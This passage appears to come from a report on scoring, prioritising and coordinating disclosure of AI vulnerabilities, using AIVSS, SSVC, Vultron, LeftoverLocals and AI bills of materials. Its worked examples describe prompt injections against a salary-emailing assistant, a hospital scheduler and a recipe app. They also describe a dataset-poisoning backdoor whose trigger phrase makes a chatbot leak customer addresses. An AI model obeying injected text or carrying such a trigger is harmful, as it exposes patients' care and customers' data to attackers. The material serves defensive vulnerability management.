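The personnel assistant makes a convenient example. The leaked salary list has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7 if the attack needs no special conditions and no action by an employee. The assistant sends email without approval, takes its instructions in ordinary language and behaves unpredictably, which adds three points to F. Half points for its limited tools, its use of context and its incomplete logs bring F to 4.5. The score is then

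8.7 + 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 9.3.

If the assessor counts the fine-tuning that reduced the success rate to 2% as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 7.7. AIVSS can reflect a lower success rate, but only in large steps. It cannot sensibly score VU#425163, because the ten factors describe an agent, and VU#425163 concerns an algorithm, which has no tools or memory.

The ten factors add least to the scores of the worst flaws. The salary leak would score 8.7 in an assistant with none of them and 10.0 in one with all ten. A flaw with a base score of zero does no technical harm, but the formula can give it up to 10.0 if the agent is powerful enough, so the score no longer describes the vulnerability. OWASP recognises that a low base score can lead to a high final one, and sensibly advises organisations in that position to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw.

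One of OWASP's examples appears to contain the same mistake that Llama 3.2 made. An attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that anyone can reach, and the agent infects internal systems. OWASP records active user interaction, though only the attacker has to do anything. The example's base score is 9.4, which the ten factors raise to 9.9. With user interaction set to none, the base score would be 10.0 and the factors would add nothing.

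OWASP cautions that its scores only rank flaws, so a one-point difference does not represent a fixed amount of harm. It advises users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. It also calls the 0.67 value for strong mitigations provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

The best evidence on whether people can apply AIVSS consistently comes from a test of an earlier version. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied a Google protocol that lets AI agents make purchases for their users. They identified 48 threats and scored them with version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the agent factors before applying the multipliers. For example, hidden text in a shop's catalogue could mislead a shopping agent before the user's authorisation was signed. This threat had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5,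 so its AIVSS score was

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Eight people from universities and industry then rated 25 of the threats. All eight rated the same five, and four rated each of the other 20, which made 120 ratings. The participants filled in the CVSS metrics and the agent factors without seeing the resulting score. Their answers produced the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings, or 92.5%. Two participants rating the same threat agreed on the band 92.3% of the time.

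Aviv and colleagues also calculated two measures of agreement that allow for chance. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984, close to the maximum of 1, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.520 to 0.978. That interval is wide because 25 threats are too few to establish how good the agreement is. The formula also hides some disagreement, because when two raters' CVSS scores differ by a full point, their final scores differ by less than half a point and often fall in the same band.

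Even so, the result suggests that people can score AI threats consistently when they know the setting. The questionnaire specified a kind of deployment for each threat, and the participants worked from a rubric after practising on two examples. Someone scoring gradient descent has no deployment to consider. In the study, an attack that reuses a payment authorisation scored 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 when several agents could use the authorisation at once.

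Consistent scores can still be wrong, and the change of formula shows how much they depend on the designers' choices. If its factor sum stayed the same, the payment attack with a single agent would score 9.3 under version 0.8, moving from Medium to Critical with no change in the protocol, the agent or the attack. No one has yet compared either version's scores with the harm that attacks caused.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection without a formula, by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that takes another user's data is Critical if it needs no action by the victim, and Important, one level lower, if it does. The salary email would be Critical whether it worked 60% or 2% of the time, but a reader can see the reason for that rating more easily than the reason for a 9.3 that combines eleven CVSS metrics, ten agent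 factors and two multipliers.

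## Can SSVC help each party decide what to do?

People can agree on how severe a flaw is and still not know what to do about it. A model's developer may be able to retrain the model, while a company that uses it can only change the software around it or switch the product off. SEI researchers designed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to help each of these parties choose its own response. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) presented SSVC as a way to avoid some problems with CVSS.

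CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a developer whose product includes a vulnerable software library but never uses the vulnerable part. The developer has little reason to hurry, whereas the library's maker probably wants a patch as soon as possible. A single score of 9.0 would hide this difference because it doesn't account for who is deciding or what they can do.

An analyst using SSVC answers a few questions, called decision points, by choosing from short lists of values. The analyst then looks up the combination of answers in a table, which gives a priority for action instead of a score. CERT/CC says the method condenses a large amount of data into a set of choices small enough for people to oversee.

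### The three trees

CERT/CC publishes example tables for three roles and also draws them as decision trees. *Prioritizing Patch Creation* is for suppliers, who decide how urgently to write a patch. *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* is for deployers, who install the patch. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* is for coordinators, who decide whether to take on a report.

| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Values | Tree |
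|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether an attack is public or in use | None, public proof of concept, active | Supplier, deployer |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate the attack | No, yes | Deployer |
| Utility | What attackers gain for their effort | Laborious, efficient, super effective | Supplier, coordinator |
| Technical impact | How much control the attacker gets | Partial, total | Supplier |
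| Public safety impact | Whether people could come to serious harm | Minimal, significant | Supplier, coordinator |
| System exposure | How easily attackers can reach the system | Small, controlled, open | Deployer |
| Human impact | Harm to people and to the organisation's work | Low, medium, high, very high | Deployer |
| Report public | Whether the details are already public | No, yes | Coordinator |
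| Supplier contacted | Whether the finder has tried to reach the supplier | No, yes | Coordinator |
| Report credibility | Whether the report is believable | Not credible, credible | Coordinator |
| Supplier cardinality | How many suppliers are responsible | One, multiple | Coordinator |
| Supplier engagement | Whether the supplier is responding | Active, unresponsive | Coordinator |

Utility combines automation with "value density", which is concentrated if each target is rich in resources and diffuse if it isn't. An attack is super effective if attackers can automate it and value density is concentrated, efficient if only one of these is true, and laborious if neither is.

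Human impact also combines two judgements. Safety impact rises from negligible (minor injuries) through marginal (major injuries) and critical (a death) to catastrophic (several deaths), with rough equivalents for financial, environmental and psychological harm. Mission impact rises from a slight disruption to the complete failure of the organisation's mission.

Suppliers and deployers choose among the same four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing at present, and "scheduled" means acting during routine maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than usual, and "immediate" means using every available resource, even if a deployer has to pause its normal operations. A coordinator can decline a report, track it without overt action, or coordinate the response.

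### One flaw in a hospital and a recipe app

In a hypothetical case, other organisations build products on a general-purpose model, called a base model. A researcher finds a way of formatting text that makes the model treat the text as an instruction from the product's maker. This works about once in 20 tries.

A hospital has built a scheduling assistant on this model. The assistant reads requests that anyone can send through the hospital's website, and it can book, move and cancel appointments. An attacker could send a request with an instruction to cancel next week's cardiology clinic. A small company uses the same model in an app that turns recipes from the web into shopping lists. An attacker could publish a recipe that makes the app add a particular brand of olive oil to every list.

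The developer releases an updated model that resists the trick. Each party then has a decision to make.

| Decision point | Model developer | Hospital | Recipe company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
| Automatable | Yes (with diffuse targets, so utility is efficient) | Yes | Yes |
| Technical impact | Partial | Not in this tree | Not in this tree |
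| Public safety impact | Significant | Not in this tree | Not in this tree |
| System exposure | Not in this tree | Open | Open |
| Human impact | Not in this tree | High | Low |
| Priority | Immediate | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |

The developer decided before it wrote the update, when the trick itself may still have been secret. "Public proof of concept" is still a fair choice, because its definition includes any vulnerability with a well-known method of exploitation, and prompt injection has one. A stricter analyst who chose "none" would get "out-of-cycle" instead of "immediate".

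A hospital patient could die after missing a cardiology appointment, which makes the safety impact critical. Staff could rebook the clinic, so the hospital's essential work would suffer but continue. Together these make the human impact high, and the IT department should install the update at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary. The recipe company's customers might only buy the wrong olive oil, so the company can install the update during routine maintenance.

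The two organisations use the same model and face the same attack, and they agree on every value except human impact. They are right to reach different answers because they have different things to lose. If the app also promised to leave out ingredients a user was allergic to, an attack could kill someone, and the company would reach the same answer as the hospital.

Small changes in judgement can matter as much as the setting. If the hospital expected major injuries but no deaths, the human impact would be medium and the priority would fall to scheduled, the same as for the recipe app. If criminals began using the trick, the hospital's priority would rise to immediate and the app's to out-of-cycle. CERT/CC's definitions omit a case a hospital could easily face, in which someone dies and one of its essential functions fails. An analyst would presumably rate the human impact as high or very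 high, and here both give the same priority.

Organisations may also disagree about how to act on identical values. CERT/CC accepts that one team may schedule work that another would do out of cycle, provided each documents its choice and applies it consistently.

### What the coordinator would do

Suppose the researcher had reported the trick privately to the developer and to CERT/CC, and the developer had replied. The report is credible, only one supplier can change the model, and the attack is efficient and could harm the public. The coordinator's table gives "track". If the developer had ignored the researcher, it would give "coordinate". This is sensible, since a researcher needs less help when the supplier responds.

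Under the policy in its *Coordinator Publication Decision*, CERT/CC expects to publish only about cases it coordinates. If it only tracks the flaw, the hospital has to hear about it from the developer or the press, unless CERT/CC later changes the status.

The outcome differs for a flaw that is already public and affects very many suppliers. VU#425163, the note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, is a good test case.

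| Decision point | The private report | VU#425163, if someone reported it today |
|---|---|---|
| Report public | No | Yes |
| Supplier contacted | Yes | No |
| Report credibility | Credible | Credible |
| Supplier cardinality | One | Multiple |
| Supplier engagement | Active | Unresponsive |
| Utility | Efficient | Efficient |
| Public safety impact | Significant | Significant |
| Outcome | Track | Decline |

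Of the 96 combinations in which a report is already public, 88 end in "decline". The other eight all involve multiple suppliers, a utility of "super effective" and a significant impact on public safety. VU#425163 affects many suppliers and could cause a car to crash, so the outcome depends on its utility, which in turn depends on value density. An analyst thinking of a single car would probably call the target diffuse and decline the report, while one thinking of a bank's identity checks might call it concentrated and coordinate. The algorithm has thousands of uses, and the analyst has to pick one, as with CVSS.

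CERT/CC's current decision tree can therefore recommend declining a report of a flaw that CERT/CC chose to publish in 2020. One reason to decline such a report is that the details are already public, so CERT/CC has no embargo to negotiate. Another is that it has no list of suppliers to contact.

But this is usually the wrong result for model flaws. The tree is based on the assumption that people affected by a public flaw can find out about it themselves. Spring and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that machine-learning researchers usually publish without warning anyone, and that the information was still not reaching those who needed it. If CERT/CC declined nearly every flaw already described in a research paper, it would miss most of the flaws it could help with.

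CERT/CC could accept such cases without taking on much work, because its definition of "coordinate" includes merely publishing or giving advice. It already has a suitable test, "public value added", which is how much a CERT/CC publication would add to the existing discussion. Analysts apply this test only when deciding whether to publish. Applying it at triage would lead CERT/CC to accept a flaw that academics have discussed for years but that no hospital's IT department has heard of.

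The table also contradicts CERT/CC's explanation of it. CERT/CC says it declines reports that are not credible, but the table recommends coordinating them if they involve multiple suppliers, a super effective attack and a significant safety impact. Analysts should follow the explanation, especially for reports about models, because a model can generate a convincing but fake "leaked" document.

### Does SSVC suit machine learning better?

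Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that SSVC "would be more easily adapted" to flaws in learning algorithms, but they gave no worked example.

The claim is most convincing for deployers. Human impact carries over to machine learning almost unchanged because it describes the organisation, not the technology. A company that sorts holiday photographs can assess its own classifier without considering whether the same flaw could cause a car crash elsewhere. Its SSVC result for VU#425163 would be "scheduled", whereas CVSS gave the whole algorithm a score of 10.0.

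Report credibility also applies well to machine-learning flaws. According to CERT/CC, judging credibility is often the only check a coordinator can make when it lacks the time, money or skill to reproduce a flaw. This is useful for an attack that fails 19 times out of 20, which a coordinator may be unable to reproduce. But it doesn't settle the argument over jailbreaks, because CERT/CC treats a factual report with no security implications as an ordinary bug report, which is out of scope.

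System exposure needs a new interpretation. CERT/CC defines it by how easily an attacker can reach a system over a network, but a prompt injection only has to get into the text that a model reads. An assistant on a closed hospital network is therefore exposed if it summarises emails from strangers. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI agent's exploitability depends on which tools and components the agent calls as it runs, and that a list of the agent's software is not enough to assess it.

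Physical attacks fit even less well. A driverless car that takes no network connections has a small exposure by CERT/CC's definition, yet anyone can attack it by putting a sticker on a road. If the attack could kill several people but attackers can't automate it, the SSVC decision is "scheduled" when exposure is small and "out-of-cycle" when it is open.

#### When attacks only sometimes work

SSVC's one allowance for chance is to rate technical impact as partial when an attack offers an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control." CERT/CC does not say how low the chance has to be, and a low chance may not matter if the attacker can repeat the attempt.

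The definition of automatable has the same difficulty, because it requires that attackers can "reliably" automate exploitation. A single message to the hospital is unreliable, but a script that sends 100 would almost certainly succeed at least once if the tries were independent. The hospital would choose "yes" and get the same priority whether the trick worked once in 20 tries or half the time. The tree has no other place for deployers to record a success rate.

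#### When "automatable" is nearly always yes

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as command injection, for which the expected answer to Automatable is "yes". CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* also recommends "yes" when nothing is known. Otherwise, an analyst should be able to sketch how an attacker would automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.

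In ordinary software, vulnerable targets can be hard to find. CERT/CC gives the example of two misconfigured machines among two million properly configured ones. Finding targets is less of an obstacle for prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same text to every hospital, even if it fails wherever the assistant uses another model. Strong defences could still justify a "no", since CERT/CC tells analysts to consider widely deployed protections.

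If exploitation is "public proof of concept" and automatable is "yes", only 12 of the deployer tree's 72 combinations remain. Nine give "scheduled" and three give "out-of-cycle", depending only on exposure and human impact. This is reasonable because deployers' systems differ in those respects.

SSVC's supplier tree works badly for the developer of a general-purpose model, who will almost always have some customer whose patients or passengers could get hurt. Public safety impact is then always significant, so every automatable attack with a public method is rated "immediate", whatever its technical impact or value density. A developer with 50 such reports cannot tell from the tree which to handle first. This is the same worst-case problem that CVSS has, with "immediate" in place of 10.0. The tree is no use for VU#425163, because gradient descent has no supplier.

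#### When no supplier can issue a fix

If no fix exists, CERT/CC advises deployers to mitigate the vulnerability or accept the risk. A successful mitigation can change the values in the tree. For example, the hospital could require staff to approve every cancellation. If this reduced the human impact to low, the priority would fall from out-of-cycle to scheduled.

A filter might not reduce exposure from open to controlled. To do that, a mitigation must "reliably interrupt" the attack, and a filter that misses one malicious message in 50 may not qualify. Requiring patients to log in would better justify a rating of "controlled", although a patient could still be the attacker.

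Mitigating such a flaw also can't take it off the deployer's list. When the method is public and the attack can be automated, the lowest priority in the deployer tree is "scheduled", even for a system with little exposure and little to lose. Staff would return to the flaw at each maintenance session and find no fix to install. CERT/CC's analysts had feared something similar if gradient descent received a CVE ID. The developer has a harder task, since "immediate" means it should release a fix as quickly as possible. It can do this for one formatting trick, but not for the model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes. SSVC is therefore more useful for exploitable instances than for weaknesses.

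Organisations can change the decision trees. CERT/CC discourages them from altering existing decision points but encourages them to add new ones. A developer could add one for the attacker's chance of success over a realistic number of attempts, which would separate an attack that works every other time from one that works once in 5,000 tries. Relabelling some "immediate" combinations as "out-of-cycle" would not separate them, because flaws with the same values would still get the same answer.

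### The evidence so far

SSVC has been used in practice with ordinary software. CISA (2022) reported that it had used SSVC to produce the first entries in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and published its own version of the tree. The factors in its 2026 patching directive closely resemble the SSVC factors exposure, automatable, technical impact and exploitation.

There is little evidence about applying SSVC to flaws in models. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses AI to apply SSVC to software. For example, *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) evaluates language models for vulnerability triage, because people have to fill in the decision points by hand and some organisations have thousands of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck has automated three of the decision points, but it relies on CVSS metrics for technical impact, so any mistake in how CVSS describes a model flaw could carry over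 into SSVC.

The most direct trial is Mansour Bahar and Wazan's 2024 test on 56 attacks. It included SSVC's supplier factors but not the deployer tree, which fits models best. No study seems to have compared SSVC's priorities with the harm that attacks on models later caused.

Their preliminary check on nine ordinary vulnerabilities is also a reason to be cautious about automated answers. The AI systems' combined SSVC values completely matched the human ones in only one case, a much worse result than for CVSS. Under CERT/CC's current supplier table, the differences would lower the priority in four of the nine cases and raise it in none. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain two of the four lower priorities. The other two came from lower ratings for technical impact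 or public safety, which are less likely to change over time.

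## Who has to be told when many products share a model?

SSVC can help a party decide how to respond to a flaw it already knows about. When many products contain the same model, someone first has to work out which companies and people the flaw affects and tell them, preferably before attackers find out.

CERT/CC exists largely because someone who discovers a flaw in one product may not know who else uses the faulty component, and the companies that use it may not know about one another. A coordinator has contacts across the industry and no competing product to sell. In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) observed that products now share so many libraries and other components that many of CERT/CC's cases require several suppliers to cooperate. He therefore treats multiparty disclosure as the normal case and a report to a single supplier as a simple version of it.

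### How Vultron works

Householder proposed a protocol called Vultron for these cases. He named it after Voltron, a cartoon about a team of defenders who join forces. The protocol defines what the parties to a case should tell each other, so that terms such as "accepted" and "fix ready" mean the same thing to all of them.

| What Vultron tracks | Main states | Who has this state |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the report | Received, invalid, valid, accepted, deferred, closed | Each party separately |
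| Progress of the fix | Supplier unaware, supplier aware, fix ready, fix deployed | Each supplier separately |
| Embargo | None, proposed, active, under revision, ended | All parties together |
| Outside events | Public aware, exploit public, attacks observed | All parties together |

One supplier may have a fix ready while another has put the report aside and a third has not opened it. With ten suppliers, each in one of four states of progress, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Outside events are simpler because, as CERT/CC's *Formal Protocol Summary* explains, they change the situation for everyone at once. If one supplier publishes the details, the customers of the other nine are exposed whether or not those suppliers have fixes ready.

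The embargo is meant to prevent this. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines it as an informal agreement not to publish information about a vulnerability until a set time, usually a few days to a few months away. It is not a contract, and CERT/CC cannot legally penalize a party that breaks it. Any party may refuse or leave the embargo. According to CERT/CC's *Interactions Between the RM and EM Models*, a party that intends to stop complying should tell the others, who may then end the embargo.

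CERT/CC recommends agreeing on an embargo early, with a small group, and then inviting others to join on the same terms. Its *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* advises that newcomers accept the embargo before they see the report. The main penalty for breaking an embargo is a damaged reputation, and a company that breaks one may not get advance notice of the next flaw. This probably deters a large chip maker, which will be involved in many more cases, but it is a weaker deterrent for a hobbyist who has published one modified language model and may never hear from CERT/CC again.

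### The supply chain of a model

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. Typically one team trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third puts it into a product. The coalition warns that with so many participants, it is hard to tell who is responsible when something fails. For disclosure, it helps to divide the chain further by what each party can change, though one company may fill several roles.

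| Party | What it can change | Reason to notify it |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | The training examples it distributes | Other developers may be using the same bad data |
| Base-model developer | The original model | It can look for the cause and release a better version |
| Fine-tuner | Its own version of the model | That version may keep the flaw after the developer repairs the original |
| Hosting platform | The model files it offers and the warnings beside them | It may know which models came from the flawed one |
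| Maintainer of a software framework | The code that trains or runs models | That code may cause the flaw or be able to block it |
| Hardware maker | Chips, firmware and drivers | The same, for hardware |
| Application maker | Filters, permissions and the choice of model | It can often limit the harm without waiting for a new model |
| Deployer | Settings, access to data, and whether to keep the product running | It knows what an attack could reach |
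| Affected people | Their passwords and their use of the service | They may need to protect themselves after a leak |

Not everyone in the table needs to hear about every flaw. A chip maker, for example, can do nothing about a jailbreak. The people affected by a flaw can rarely do much before there is a fix, but if someone has already taken their data, they have the strongest claim to be told.

Some companies refuse to share an embargoed report with anyone who can't help write the fix. CERT/CC considers this reasonable in simple cases but inadequate when a flaw crosses industries, affects systems such as critical infrastructure, or requires outside experts to understand it. A flaw in a general-purpose model could easily meet all three conditions, so there is a good case for sharing the report with some deployers and independent researchers.

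Application makers may also need help understanding the report. CERT/CC notes that suppliers sometimes build a third party's model into their products as an opaque object that they have difficulty examining. Many new suppliers are surprised to receive a vulnerability report, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial.

### A flaw traced to a shared model

Suppose a researcher is testing an energy company's customer-service chatbot, which can read letters that customers upload and look up their accounts. The researcher finds that when a letter contains a certain nonsense phrase, the chatbot follows any instruction that comes after it, including one to reveal another customer's address.

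The chatbot's maker used a model that a small firm had fine-tuned from Lapwing, an imaginary open-weight base model, meaning that anyone can download its learned numbers and run it on their own machines. The researcher tries the phrase on Lapwing itself, where it works in 45 of 50 attempts. It never works on two unrelated models, but it works on eight of ten other models fine-tuned from Lapwing. The cause is therefore probably in Lapwing, and the other two descendants may have lost the behaviour during fine-tuning. Lapwing's developer later discovers that someone planted the phrase in a public dataset.

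| When | Who hears about it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The energy company and the chatbot's maker | Stop the chatbot from looking up accounts, and search its logs for the phrase |
| First day | Lapwing's developer and CERT/CC | Look for the cause, and for other affected parties |
| First weeks | The fine-tuner and the hosting platform | Prepare to repeat the fine-tuning, and list Lapwing's other descendants |
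| First weeks, once the developer has found the cause | The data provider and other developers who used the dataset | Remove the planted text, and test their own models |
| Before publication | Publishers of the most widely used descendants, and a few deployers such as hospitals | Test a repaired model, or limit what their products can do |
| Publication | Everyone else | Update, limit or withdraw their products |

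The energy company and the chatbot's maker should be told first because they can protect customers within hours, long before anyone has retrained Lapwing. If the logs show that someone used the phrase to read customers' accounts, the energy company should also tell those customers. Privacy law may require this before the embargo ends. The company can tell them that their addresses leaked and still keep the phrase secret.

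Several parties can fix only part of the problem. The data provider can clean its dataset but can't change models already trained on it. The hosting platform can remove Lapwing from its site but can't delete the copies people have downloaded. Repairing Lapwing doesn't fix the models that were fine-tuned from it. Each fine-tuner has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result, and some will have abandoned their models.

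Many of the people who need to know are impossible to find. For example, the platform might list 400 models whose publishers named Lapwing as the parent, but 150 of those publishers might have left no contact details. Other people will have renamed Lapwing, merged it with another model, or downloaded it for use inside a company without publishing anything. Someone may also have trained a different model on Lapwing's answers, and only testing would show whether that model had picked up the same behavior. Only a public advisory can reach these people.

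#### If only the developer can run the model

The case would be much simpler if Lapwing were available only through its developer's interface. The developer would control the servers holding every copy, so it could change them all at once and search its logs for the phrase. It could also identify the customers who had fine-tuned Lapwing, because their versions would be on the same servers.

In Householder's ranking, the best outcome is to deploy a fix before the public learns of the flaw, but few suppliers can achieve this. Deployers normally have to install the fix, so the supplier has to tell them about it, which also tells the public. The developer of a hosted model can often avoid this problem by making the fix on its own servers, as Microsoft did with Copilot before anyone published EchoLeak. Only the researcher, the coordinator and the developer might need to know the phrase in advance.

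The developer would still have to tell application makers afterwards, because they need to check whether anyone exploited the flaw in their products, and because a change to the model may affect how those products behave. The developer also knows only its direct customers. The chatbot's maker has an account with the developer, but the energy company may not know that its chatbot uses Lapwing.

Outsiders would also depend more on the developer's cooperation. The researcher could not download Lapwing to look for the cause or test the repair privately. If the developer of a hosted model ignores a report, application makers can only add their own protections or switch to another model, whereas somebody else can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish a safer version.

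### LeftoverLocals

CERT/CC handled a large case of this kind in 2023 and 2024, though the flaw was in graphics processors rather than a model. Graphics processors do most of the arithmetic for machine learning, and some of them failed to clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. An attacker running a program on the same machine could read what another program had left there. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company, used the leak to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The flaw received a single identifier, CVE-2023-4969.

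| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | Trail of Bits reports the flaw to CERT/CC |
| 11 September | CERT/CC starts contacting suppliers and sets a preliminary publication date of 11 December |
| 14 and 15 September | AMD and Qualcomm acknowledge the report |
| 22 September | The Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for graphics processors, receives the report |
| 29 September | NVIDIA confirms that the flaw does not affect its products |
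| 22 November | Trail of Bits extends the embargo to 16 January because suppliers want more time |
| December | Imagination releases a fix to its customers |
| 11 January 2024 | Trail of Bits learns that Qualcomm has a patch for some devices |
| 13 January | Apple confirms that its A17 and M3 processors contain fixes |
| 14 January | Google tells Trail of Bits that the flaw affects some Imagination processors |
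| 16 January | Trail of Bits and CERT/CC publish |

Trail of Bits had tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. The one Imagination device it tested showed no leak, so the researchers learned only two days before publication that Imagination processors were also affected. Imagination had already released its fix. A finder's list of affected suppliers can therefore be incomplete even after months of work.

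Many parties could address the flaw. Chip makers could change their firmware or drivers, and Google added mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm processors to ChromeOS. Programmers could clear the memory in their own software, though Trail of Bits warned that many would find this hard because the relevant code is often deep inside other people's libraries. Operators could stop unrelated users from sharing a processor. The CERT Coordination Center expected that a solution would need hardware makers, library providers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies to cooperate.

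Khronos was a particularly useful organization to tell because it put the researchers in touch with representatives of affected companies and considered changes to its specifications and tests, though it had no chip of its own to repair. Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, a connection that an outsider might have lacked.

A coordinator can give suppliers time and information but can't make them finish a fix or even reply. The parties kept the embargo until the agreed date, 130 days after the first report, but AMD's devices were still vulnerable at publication. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's eventual mitigation, a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the processor and clears its registers between them. Trail of Bits had also found the leak on an Apple MacBook Air with an M2 processor six days before publication. Apple did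 not respond until 13 January, despite several attempts to reach it through CERT/CC.

CERT/CC's official list of suppliers also has some oddities. In its machine-readable record, CERT/CC marks Apple, AMD, Imagination, Red Hat and the Android Open Source Project as affected, and NVIDIA, Intel, Arm, Microsoft and Adobe as unaffected. Microsoft had replied that the behaviour was "by design". The list omits Qualcomm, although the summary in the same record names it as affected, so a security team that searched only the list would miss one of the main suppliers. The list also includes Vivante Health, possibly through confusion with Vivante, a brand of graphics processor.

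CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots covers a multiparty case with no known shared component. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days' notice. Only DeepSeek has a statement in the note, and the other six companies' status is "unknown". Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies. Each developer had to change its own service to address the jailbreaks, whereas with LeftoverLocals an engineer could check whether a processor cleared its memory, and chip makers could pass fixes down to the products that used their chips. The note does not name any businesses that had built products on the affected developers' models.

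### The missing inventory

Coordinators still have no list of which products use which algorithms and models, a gap that Spring and colleagues pointed out in 2020. At the time, the industry was developing the software bill of materials (SBOM) to address a similar problem with software libraries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes an SBOM as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application or system. If a chatbot contains a library that contains another library, the SBOM should show both.

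Governments have since agreed on much of what such inventories should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several other countries also signed, replaced a US list from 2021. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published separate minimum elements for AI. These supplement an ordinary SBOM, because AI systems also contain ordinary software. The AI guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), though parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

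The chatbot's bill of materials would be useful in the Lapwing case only if it listed the fine-tuned model, its exact version and its parent. A digital fingerprint of the file is not enough, because every fine-tuned copy has a different one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording where every earlier model or checkpoint (a saved stage of training) came from, including indirect dependencies. With that record, the energy company could search its inventory for Lapwing on the day of the advisory, even if it had never heard of the firm that fine-tuned the model.

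The bill should also identify the training data, since other developers may have used the poisoned dataset. Companies often can't publish their data, but *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes how a bill can refer to a dataset and bind it cryptographically to the model without including the data. A developer could then tell whether it had trained on the poisoned version.

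Much of this information is missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined bills of materials generated from public model repositories on Hugging Face. The bills had all the required structure but limited AI-specific documentation. Repositories often lacked machine-readable information about a model's origins, datasets and limitations. A bill can therefore pass a format check without helping anyone trace a flaw to Lapwing.

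Even a complete bill lists the contents of only one product, which suits a deployer checking its own systems. But a coordinator needs to know which products contain a given model, and can find out only if someone collects many companies' bills and makes them searchable. Companies that want to keep their choice of model secret will resist sharing theirs. Bills also can't list copies that people run privately, and an entry for a hosted model goes out of date if the developer replaces the model without changing its name. By 2026 the industry had forms for listing models but had not built the inventory that Spring and colleagues wanted.

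### How many people to tell

CERT/CC advises including all known suppliers of the affected software in a case. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to limit an embargo to the smallest group that can deal with the problem. It recommends a small group because embargoes fail more often as they grow larger and last longer.

Suppose each party has a 1% chance of leaking the information, independently of the others. The chance that n parties all keep the secret is

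0.99ⁿ.

The chance that no party leaks is 98% for two parties and 82% for 20, but only 13% for 200. An embargo that included every known publisher of a Lapwing descendant would almost certainly fail. In practice, the chance of a leak varies between parties, so one careless company may add more risk than ten careful ones.

A coordinator can weigh each new invitation in a similar way. Suppose the parties already in the embargo will have protected 600 deployed copies by the publication date. Inviting another fine-tuner adds a 1% chance of a leak that exposes all 600 early, an expected loss of six copies. If the fine-tuner's model is in 50 products, the invitation is worth the risk. If it is in two, the fine-tuner should probably wait for the public advisory. No coordinator has figures this exact, and a copy in a hospital matters more than one in a recipe app, but the comparison shows why it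 makes sense to invite the publishers of popular models and leave out most others.

Judging which parties can be trusted to keep a flaw secret is harder. CERT/CC advises treating parties known to leak as if they had a very short disclosure policy, so they may learn of the flaw only when everyone else does. Its example is a company that national law requires to report vulnerabilities to a government agency not bound by the embargo. The issue is likely to come up often with models because leading developers are in rival countries. For the 2025 jailbreaks, CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on the same day as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

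Leaks can come from people who never received the report. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim told the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent details to a private list for makers of Linux distributions on 7 May. An outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws that same day. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) reports that the outsider had worked out the flaw from a public change to the kernel's code. Withholding the details from the distributions would therefore not have prevented the leak, and would have left them even less prepared.

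The post argues more broadly that embargoes no longer work, because AI tools make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw independently. This is a good reason to keep embargoes short, but LeftoverLocals shows that a large group can sometimes keep a secret for months. The post is also about flaws in source code, which a tool can scan. Open-weight models may be somewhat safer in one respect, because an outsider who compares the old and new versions of Lapwing sees millions of changed numbers and no line of code that reveals the phrase. However, the developer would reveal the phrase by publishing the examples used to train the model to ignore it.

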